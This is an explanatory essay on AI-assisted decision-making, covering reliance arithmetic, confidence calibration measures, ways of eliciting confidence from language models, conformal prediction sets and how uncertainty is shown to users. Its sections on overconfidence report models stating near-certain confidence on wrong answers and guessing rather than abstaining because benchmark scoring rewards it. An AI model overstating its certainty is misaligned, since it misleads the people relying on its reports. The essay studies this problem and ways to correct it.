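# How AI systems explain their advice, show uncertainty and let users control when recommendations appear

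## An AI adviser, its user and what counts as help

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer or an action, usually called a recommendation or advice, and a person makes the final decision. Lenders work this way when they assess loan applications, as do doctors who read scans, judges who set bail, and someone who asks a chatbot whether a rash needs a doctor and then decides. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 100 papers, gives the common reason for keeping a person involved: in high-stakes fields, full automation raises safety, ethical and legal concerns, while people working without AI can be slow and inaccurate.

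A loan officer at a bank might see six figures for each application: the applicant's monthly income and credit score, the size of the loan, its interest rate, the number of months to repay it and the monthly instalment. For one application, her screen also shows a recommendation to refuse, a confidence of 80% and a one-sentence explanation that the instalment is high for this income. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave participants in a lending experiment the same six figures, taken from the records of Lending Club, a platform on which individuals lent money to one another.

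Confidence here means the AI's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Calibration is how well such estimates match actual results. An explanation is anything on the screen that shows the officer why the AI made the recommendation or why she should believe it. She can follow the recommendation or overrule it, and she is responsible for the result. She may also know something that the six figures don't include, such as that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month.

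### From written rules to language models

In the 1970s, AI advisers were expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University wrote to recommend antibiotics for severe infections, had several hundred rules. A doctor could ask why the program needed a particular test result, or how it had reached a conclusion, and it printed the rules it was using. These explanations were accurate because the program reached its conclusions by applying those rules. Its uncertainty figures were less well founded, since specialists had used their judgement to estimate them for each rule.

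Statistical predictors instead learned patterns from past cases. Jakubik and colleagues had data on 1.33 million finished Lending Club loans, including their outcomes. A learning program can use such records to produce a formula that turns the six figures into a probability of default. If the formula is simple, a reader can see how much each figure counts. This is not possible with the many layers of weights in a deep neural network, so researchers began to build separate methods that approximate the reasons after the fact. This raised the problem of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the answer. More of the studies surveyed by Lai and colleagues used simple models than deep networks. Some used no model, and the researchers wrote the recommendations and reasons by hand.

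A language model, a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text, can give an answer, a reason and even a confidence figure in the same fluent prose. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5.1 to act as an experienced German car appraiser. For each used-car listing, it returned a verdict of reasonable or overpriced and a short explanation. This required no specially designed explanation method, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the explanation describes how the model reached its verdict.

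Users of a language model can also ask it for another reason, or ask a question that has no single right answer. Established measures of help begin to fail in these cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, reports that researchers have mostly used tasks with a known answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting the advice. The definitions and arithmetic below apply to such tasks, which still cover many uses, such as making a diagnosis, deciding on a loan or answering a factual question.

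### What an explanation is for

People ask for explanations for at least three purposes, and an explanation that serves one of them well may be useless for the others.

One purpose of an explanation is to justify the decision. "The instalment would take 38% of monthly income" is a reason that a loan officer can check against the file and repeat to the applicant. The explanation succeeds if the reason is true and relevant to the case.

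Another purpose is to reveal uncertainty. For example, the screen might show that few past borrowers resembled this one, or that a slightly higher income would have changed the recommendation to an approval. Either fact is a sign to the officer that the AI may be wrong about this borrower, though neither justifies a refusal. Such warnings are useful if they appear more often with wrong recommendations than with right ones.

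An explanation can also teach the user about the system, such as that it uses only the six figures, that its training loans end in 2018, or that it makes more errors with seasonal incomes. The officer can use this knowledge on later applications, so the explanation's success would show in her later decisions. In their survey, Lai and colleagues similarly distinguish information about a single prediction, including its uncertainty and the reasons for it, from information about the whole model, such as its accuracy or training data.

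The purposes can conflict. A language model, like a good writer, can produce a plausible paragraph for refusing almost any applicant. When the recommendation is wrong, the officer needs a warning, and a more convincing justification serves them worse. A pilot lending experiment by Jakubik and colleagues, with 121 lay participants, offers tentative evidence of this. Participants who saw an explanation stating the expected profit from lending and from refusing tended to follow wrong recommendations more often.

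### Reliance and its failures

Reliance means following the AI's recommendation in the final decision, which is a behaviour an observer can count. Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. The officer overrelies if she refuses a sound borrower because the AI recommended refusal. Approving a bad loan despite the AI's correct warning is underreliance.

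Much of the later discussion uses error recovery, the share of cases with a wrong recommendation in which the person still reaches the right answer. For the loan officer, this is the same as rejecting the wrong advice, because she has only two options. But a doctor choosing among five diagnoses can reject the AI's wrong one and pick another wrong one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore count a recovery only when the participant rejects the AI's answer and picks the correct one.

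How often someone follows an AI's advice is a poor measure of how well they decide. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten decisions and an AI that is right on seven. If a user follows the seven correct recommendations and overrules the other three, all ten of her decisions are correct. If she follows the three wrong recommendations and only four of the correct ones, just four of her decisions are correct. She follows 70% of the recommendations in both cases.

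The difference is her discrimination, or ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. People usually have some of this ability, but often not much. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

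An officer who agrees with the AI may not have been influenced by it, because they might have refused the loan anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when an experiment records the person's own answer first and that answer already matches the advice, researchers cannot infer reliance from the outcome. For this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, count only the cases in which the person's answer and the AI's differ. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had participants decide once alone and again after seeing the advice. This isolates the effect of the advice, but Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no unaided first attempt, and that people may cling to a first answer once they have given it. The arithmetic below uses only the final decision, so it works for either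 set-up.

### Why trust ratings will not do

Trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, whereas people decide whether to rely on it case by case. Many studies ask users whether they trust the system, which is far easier than observing reliance, and some treat the answers as a measure of reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. An officer with forty files to clear before evening may follow a system she distrusts, and a colleague who thinks highly of the system may often overrule it because he has more confidence in his own judgment.

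Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked participants how closely they related to the AI, including how much they trusted it. Scores rose with both accuracy (a correlation of 0.26) and overreliance (0.22), as would be expected if people who feel well disposed towards an AI follow it more, whether it is right or wrong. Both correlations are weak, and 0.22 corresponds to about 5% of the variation in overreliance. The study also found no correlation between how competent participants felt and how much they learned. If a bank surveys its officers and finds that their trust in an AI is rising, it still knows very little about how many bad recommendations they catch.

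### When the person adds something to the AI

"Help" can mean two things here. The officer may decide better with the AI than she would alone, or the two together may decide better than either would alone, which is much harder to achieve. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls the first augmentation and the second complementarity. An experiment by Cohen and colleagues with hard visual puzzles found a lot of augmentation and hardly any complementarity. Participants without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while groups with different forms of AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The AI alone solved 60%, so most of the groups with AI support would have done best by copying its answers.

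A short formula accounts for results like these. Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of its right recommendations that the person follows, and r the person's error recovery. Then:

final accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

The person can reach a correct decision in only two ways. Either the AI is right and the person follows its advice, which the term p·a covers, or the AI is wrong and the person finds the right answer anyway, which the term (1 − p)·r covers.

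Suppose the loan officer now has an AI that is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8). She follows 90% of its right recommendations (a = 0.9) and corrects 30% of its errors (r = 0.3). Her final accuracy is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.78, which is lower than the AI's accuracy of 0.80 without her.

Suppose the AI advises the officer on 1,000 applications and gets 800 right and 200 wrong. She overrules 80 of the right recommendations and 60 of the wrong ones, so the bank makes 20 fewer correct decisions than if it had always followed the AI. Her judgement still has value, because she overrules 30% of the wrong recommendations but only 10% of the right ones.

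To beat the AI, she has to rescue more decisions than she spoils. Setting the formula greater than p and rearranging gives the condition:

(1 − p)·r > p·(1 − a)

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.08, so r must exceed 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4. An officer who caught just over two in five of the AI's errors, while spoiling no more of its right answers than before, would justify her role on accuracy alone. If she is more accurate than the AI when working unaided, she also has to beat her own unaided score.

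Suppose the bank then buys a better system, with p = 0.95, and she still follows 90% of its right recommendations. Out of 1,000 applications, the AI now gets 950 right, and she wrongly overrules 95 of those. Even if she corrected all 50 of the AI's errors, her accuracy would be 0.905, below the AI's 0.95. Meeting the condition would require an r above 1.9, but r cannot exceed 1, so she can meet it only by raising a. If she corrected every error, she would have to follow more than 94.7% of the right recommendations. At her actual correction rate of 30%, she would have to follow more than 98.4%, so she could overrule no more than about one right recommendation in 63.

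Schoeffer and colleagues derive related limits from the overall share of recommendations that a person follows. If the AI's accuracy is p, anyone who follows less than 2p − 1 of its recommendations will be less accurate than the AI. For a 95% accurate system, that threshold is 90%. They also show that a person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones cannot be expected to beat an AI that does better than chance. With a 70% accurate AI, following 70% of the recommendations at random gives an expected accuracy of 58%.

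The table applies the formula to some measured behaviour. The last column gives the error recovery that would have been needed, at the observed value of a, to beat the AI.

| Case | p | a | r | Final accuracy | r needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer, first system | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Loan officer, better system, every error caught | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.905 | 1.90 (impossible) |
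| Used-car prices, verdict only (Mishra and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.678 | 0.438 | 0.618 | 0.97 |
| Law school test questions, answer only (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0.485 | 0.56 |
| The same questions, answer with a model-written explanation | 0.60 | 0.892 | 0.475 | 0.725 | 0.16 |

Participants in the used-car experiment caught 44% of the AI's errors but still scored 13 points lower than the AI, because they rejected a third of its good advice. Across all versions of the display, overruling the AI was more than twice as likely to add a mistake as to remove one.

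Only the last row shows higher accuracy than the AI alone. This is partly because the researchers picked questions so that the model was right on exactly six in ten, which left many errors to catch. With the same a and r, a 95% accurate model would give a result of 0.87, eight points worse than the model alone, though people might behave differently with a better model. The experiment also had no group answering these questions without AI, so it cannot show that people did better with the AI than they would have on their own.

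In a theoretical model by Amin and colleagues, advice is worth what it adds to the person's own knowledge, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. The mistake they study is double counting. The officer worries about the high instalment, sees that the AI recommends refusal and treats this as a second piece of evidence, although the AI based its recommendation on the same instalment. When the person's evidence and the AI's overlap moderately, a weak AI can leave the person deciding worse than with no AI. If AI systems keep improving while people's use of them stays the same, the AI alone eventually decides best. Design can change how people use the AI, though, because a and r depend partly on what the officer sees and when.

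Accuracy is a crude measure here because it gives a missed default and a wrongly refused borrower the same weight, which neither the bank nor the borrower would. Borrowers fully repaid about 80% of the finished loans in the Lending Club data, so a program that always recommended approval would score p = 0.8 on them while giving the officer no information about which applicants would repay. Jakubik and colleagues mention a further difficulty in lending, which is that the outcome appears only for the option someone chose. The bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it cannot calculate p, a and r from its own records alone.

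### What the designer gets to decide

Raising a is easy if r does not matter, because an officer who is persuaded to follow all the advice matches the AI exactly and catches none of its errors. It is just as easy to raise r if a is allowed to fall. Each point of a is worth four points of r at p = 0.8 and nineteen at p = 0.95, so a general appeal to be more sceptical does more harm as the AI improves. Complementarity requires the officer to be sceptical in the right cases, and the designer of her screen has three decisions to make about how to support this.

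The first question is what to tell the officer about the AI's uncertainty. A confidence figure can direct her attention to the applications where the AI is most likely to be wrong, if the figure is lower for those applications and she reads it as intended.

An explanation may help the user find an error if it gives her something to check, such as an income she can compare with a payslip. One that only restates the recommendation at greater length gives her more to read and no better grounds for deciding.

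The designer must also decide when the recommendation appears. An officer who sees "refuse" before she opens the file may never form her own view, which she needs to correct the AI's errors. Making her decide first protects that view, but it takes her extra time on the 800 applications in 1,000 that the AI already had right.

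## Estimating how likely an AI answer is to be right

An 80% confidence figure on a loan officer's screen could be a probability computed inside the model, a number the model wrote because a prompt asked for one, or the share of repeated runs in which the model gave the same answer. These figures can differ widely for the same loan application. Choosing among them requires some way to score each against actual results.

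### Scoring confidence against results

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, give the usual definition of calibration: if an AI gives many answers with 45% confidence, about 45% of them should be right. To measure how far an AI falls short, researchers group its answers by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, to get the expected calibration error, or calibration error for short.

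Suppose the officer's AI makes 100 recommendations. It attaches 90% to 60 of them, and 48 of those are right, which is 80%. It attaches 60% to the other 40, and 22 of those are right, which is 55%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so:

calibration error = (0.6 × 0.10) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.08

The Brier score is calculated from individual answers, without grouping them. Each answer's penalty is the squared difference between its confidence and 1 if it was right, or 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average of these penalties, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, the penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 60%, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36.

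Brier score = (48 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 + 22 × 0.16 + 18 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.202

If another AI gave the same 100 recommendations but attached 70% confidence to every one, its calibration error would be 0, because 70 are right. Its Brier score would be 0.21, slightly worse than the first AI's, and its confidence would be useless for deciding which files to check. An officer with time to re-examine 40 files could take the 40 that the first AI marked at 60% and find 18 of the 30 errors. With the second AI, she would have to pick files at random and would find 12 errors on average.

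The second AI lacks discrimination, which is usually measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence is constant or random, and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. In the example, the first AI scores 0.64 and the second 0.5.

Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. If the bank has outcomes for past cases, it can replace 90% confidence with 80% and 60% with 55%. The calibration error falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.195, but the AUROC stays at 0.64 because the order of the answers hasn't changed. A standard version of this repair, isotonic regression, fits a rising curve from raw confidence to observed accuracy. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applied it and reports better calibration.

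The Brier score also rewards honest reporting. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the AI reports q, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest when q equals p, so overstating or understating confidence increases the expected penalty. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Calibration error is not a proper scoring rule, and its value also changes with how the researcher groups the answers. For these reasons, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the Brier score as their main measure in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of 15 models.

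Both scores can mislead a buyer comparing two models. If both models always report 90% confidence, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, their calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.30, even though they report confidence in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, removed this effect by, for example, comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. Such corrections often changed which model looked better calibrated, in some settings for more than half of the comparisons. They tested only open models, but the arithmetic applies to any model.

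### Getting a figure out of the model

A statistical predictor, such as one that estimates loan defaults, already computes a probability for each possible outcome, so no extra step is needed to estimate its confidence. A language model also computes probabilities, but for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, a designer can use the probability of each option's letter. Confidence in a free-text answer is harder to estimate because the probabilities apply to a particular wording. If a model divides its probability between "ringworm" and "tinea corporis", two names for the same rash, the probability of either name understates the model's confidence in the diagnosis.

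Models that reason in writing before they answer create the opposite distortion. The reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model states it, so the answer's tokens get very high probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a calibration error of 0.36 when these probabilities were used as confidence on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The inflated probabilities still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other method compared there, with an AUROC of 0.72. But many companies don't release token probabilities for their models.

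Asking the model how confident it is takes the least computation of the alternatives, since it adds only a few tokens, and it works with any model. In ConfidenceBench, the model chooses an option from A to D and gives a number from 0 to 100 for the probability that its choice is right. Most of the 53 papers on verbalised uncertainty that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed use prompts and numbers in this way. However, the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its reply, so it need not match the model's internal probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities separated right from wrong answers substantially better.

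A designer can also have the model grade its own answer. In a method known as P(True), the designer sends the model a second prompt with the question and the finished answer and asks how likely the answer is to be true. This requires one more call to the model. The model has the same gaps in its knowledge when it grades as when it answers, so the error that produced a wrong answer can also lead it to give that answer a high grade.

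Sampling means asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and measuring how often the answers agree. Suppose ten attempts to name a rash yield "ringworm" four times, "tinea corporis" three times and "eczema" three times. Comparing the exact words gives the leading answer, ringworm, 40% support. Grouping answers by meaning raises that to 70%, because tinea corporis is the medical name for ringworm.

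Semantic entropy is calculated from these groups as −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of samples in each group. It is 0 when every sample means the same thing. For the rash, entropy is 1.09 when answers are grouped by exact wording and 0.61 when they are grouped by meaning. The designer needs a reliable way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, often another model. The main drawback is that ten full answers take about ten times as much computation as one, which is a lot for a model that reasons at length. Sampling also misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

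### A comparison of the cheap methods

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 100 trivia questions, using DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, graded that answer in a second call, and then answered the question three more times. The researchers checked every apparent error by hand and dropped one disputed question.

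| Source of confidence | Extra calls | DeepSeek AUROC | DeepSeek Brier | Sonnet AUROC | Sonnet Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0 | 0.956 | 0.042 | 0.937 | 0.049 |
| Model grades its answer | 1 | 0.920 | 0.132 | 0.959 | 0.061 |
| Agreement with three new answers | 3 | 0.765 | 0.057 | 0.790 | 0.148 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 3 | 0.973 | 0.040 | 0.926 | 0.069 |

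The confidence figure that took no extra work to produce did about as well as any other. Grading was the best way to rank Sonnet's answers, but it made DeepSeek look much less reliable than it was, giving an average confidence of 78% when 91% of its answers were right. Giving every DeepSeek answer a confidence of 91% would have produced a better Brier score, about 0.083, but would not have ranked the answers.

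Agreement between repeated answers did worst at separating right answers from wrong ones, because the models sometimes repeated their mistakes. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three new answers repeated the original mistake. One of these was a false claim about where ambulances originated. If an officer asks a chatbot the same question four times and gets the same reply, the model is consistent, but this is weaker evidence that the reply is right than four independent opinions would be.

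The study is too small to separate methods with similar results, because each model made only eight or nine errors. It also put sampling at a disadvantage, since three extra answers allow only four possible scores and the program matched wording against lists of accepted answers instead of grouping answers by meaning. More samples and better grouping would give finer scores, but they would not reveal an error that the model makes every time.

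Small changes to the prompt also changed the confidence that models reported. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for its confidence again, once in different words and once as the chance that the answer was wrong. The figure moved by 4 to 8 points on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers moved from one side of 80% to the other, so an interface that labels answers above 80% as "high confidence" could change up to 9% of its labels because someone edited the prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models give more stable figures across prompts, but a designer who changes the wording should still measure calibration again.

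Automatic marking put DeepSeek's accuracy at 86%, and hand-checking corrected this to 91%. The gap arose partly because the automatic marker rejected right answers in an unexpected form. Hand-checking matters in any similar test because these marking errors make a model look overconfident when its answers are right.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction turns any of these confidence scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. Suppose a hospital has 99 past scans with known diagnoses. For each scan, a program subtracts the probability the model gave the true diagnosis from 1, so a higher score means the model did worse. The program uses the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as its limit. If that limit is 0.85, the set for a new scan includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. The set might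 contain only pneumonia for a clear scan, but pneumonia, bronchitis and tuberculosis for a doubtful one.

On average, at least 90% of such sets contain the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets. But it requires new patients to resemble past ones, so it can fail if the hospital buys a new scanner or an epidemic changes the mix of diseases. Once the labelled cases exist, computing a set takes very little work.

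The guarantee applies to all cases taken together, so it can mislead a user who is looking at just one. Suppose the loan officer's AI returns "approve", "refuse" or both, and its sets contain the right decision for 900 of 1,000 applications. It returns both for 400 applications, and those sets always contain the right decision. All 100 misses are therefore among the 600 single recommendations, so only 83% of these are right. The overall figure can also hide differences between groups, such as 97% coverage for salaried applicants and 70% for the self-employed. With free text, the program can only choose among answers that the model has generated, so no set can include a right answer if the model hasn't produced one.

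Experiments with people partly support the use of conformal sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets of the same coverage. The benefit came from varying the size of the sets, with smaller sets for easy cases and larger ones for hard cases. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compares conformal sets with simpler displays. On easy images, the sets did no better than showing the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers, and sometimes did worse. They had some advantage on images unlike the model's training data, mainly when the sets were small and left users fewer labels to choose from.

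### How well current models do

Measurements from 2026 mostly find that AI systems' confidence figures are too high but still useful for ranking answers. In ConfidenceBench, published in July, Brier scores, where lower is better, ran from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

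Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each. When GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents, it rated its confidence between 90% and 100% for every answer. Its confidence averaged 98.5% but its accuracy was 83%, so an analyst could not have used the ratings to decide which answers to check. Claude Fable 5 was much better calibrated at the top of its range, where its confidence averaged 94.5% and its accuracy was 95%. However, only 65% of the answers it rated in the 80s were right.

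When irrelevant documents were mixed in, the six models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80% or more. This share falls to about half under a revised marking scheme, because the original marking had counted some right answers as wrong over details such as date formats.

The GPT-6 models of autumn 2026 have the same tendency. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked models to judge whether texts contained fabricated claims, and measured calibration errors of 0.157 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.187 for GPT-6 Luna. Calibration depended more on the kind of fabrication than on the model. On one kind, Luna was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%. A vendor's overall calibration figure may therefore be a poor guide to a particular user's cases.

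The largest gap between forecast and result comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then to try to resolve them. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351. Forecasting 50% on every problem would have scored 0.25.

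Its AUROC was nonetheless 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the highest-rated problems. This was a hard test because the model selected the problems that looked most promising, which were likely to include many whose difficulty it had underestimated. It also had to forecast success before attempting the problems, which is harder than judging a finished answer.

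More reasoning doesn't reliably improve a model's confidence estimates. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they solved a problem. Calibration was generally better afterward, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's became substantially worse on logic problems.

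### Why models are overconfident

Language models are fairly well calibrated, in one sense, after pretraining. During this stage, a model learns to predict text and is penalized when its probabilities are too high or too low. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if scaling all of a model's high probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, training has not yet reached its optimum. The paper also reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards good outputs.

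"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes persistent confident errors mainly to the way developers score answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", as did nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined. A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A developer who tunes a model to score well on these benchmarks will end up with a model that guesses when it is unsure.

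They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a target of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 points on average, so the model should decline, while one with an 80% chance is worth 0.2. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, also penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, because it guessed less often when it lacked the answer.

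The argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated confidence figures. The usual marking rewards only right answers, so a correct guess earns the same score whether the model states 30% or 99% confidence. A model could therefore guess on every question and report an accurate 30% confidence without losing marks, but the marking gives it no incentive to report its confidence accurately.

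Damani and colleagues observed the result when they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA using only this reward. Its calibration error on those questions fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. These numbers imply that average confidence also rose, from about 93% to nearly 100%. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed, calibration error grew from 0.40 to 0.46. The AUROC after training was 0.50 on both HotpotQA and the other sets, so the model's stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

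### Training for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0, so a right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong one at 10% loses only 0.01. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that chance as its confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right, reporting p gives the highest expected reward, which is p². An absurd answer given with 0% confidence incurs no penalty, but it also earns nothing. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that this reward is equivalent to scoring the model at every possible confidence target at once, which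 connects it to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced calibration error to 0.03 and raised AUROC to 0.69, while accuracy stayed within a point of the accuracy after ordinary training. On mathematics, calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 after ordinary training. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, it was 0.21, which is less than half the error after ordinary training but still large enough to mislead a user.

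Others have had trouble reproducing such gains. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt with a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter model. After more than 400 training steps, average confidence was still between 91% and 93%, while accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so this result doesn't refute the method. A plausible reason for the failure is that reinforcement learning strengthens some of the outputs a model already produces. If the model almost never states 40% confidence, training has few chances to reinforce that answer.

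Supervised training avoids this problem by showing the model examples with suitable confidence figures. It reduced the same 14-billion-parameter model's calibration error to 0.031 on familiar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also used supervised training and averaged the confidence of sampled answers that agreed. Together, these steps cut calibration error from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar material and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other material.

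The weaker results on unfamiliar material may reflect what such training teaches. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual questions before answering. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics the researchers had kept out of the training data.

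On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, one model's new confidence figures matched its accuracy almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). On medical topics further from its training, the same model's figures followed the consistency of its answers (0.94) more closely than their accuracy (0.81). The model reported high confidence when it reliably chose the same wrong option.

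Consistency is a good guide for a model that is usually right, which is why the overall correlations look strong. It fails on errors the model makes every time, which sampling also misses. A hospital that buys a model with calibration training still has to check the model's confidence against confirmed diagnoses from its own patients, and to examine high-confidence wrong answers separately.

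## Telling the user how uncertain the answer is

A calibrated confidence figure helps the loan officer only if she sees it in a form she can act on. A designer can show it as a percentage, have the model hedge in words, or highlight the doubtful words and claims. Many products print the same general warning under every answer, and some have the model ask the user a question before it answers. Users who get no such signal have to judge how uncertain an answer is from its prose, which they do poorly.

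### What people read into an ordinary answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 122 people a series of questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the answers' accuracy. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old, but the problem doesn't depend on their age.

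In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. Long explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUROC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

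Readers also treat the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people rely on a plain answer even more often than on one that includes a phrase such as "I'm certain". Plain answers have been common. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

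### Percentages

A percentage gives the user the most information but also the most work, because she has to decide whether 80%, for example, is high enough to act on. That depends on what a mistake and a check would each cost. Suppose a wrong decision costs the bank $2,000, and a call to the applicant's employer takes $50 of the officer's time and always settles the matter. The call is worth making whenever the chance of error is above 50 / 2,000, or 2.5%, so she should make it at 80% confidence and even at 95%. Someone choosing a film can follow an 80% recommendation without checking, because a bad choice matters little.

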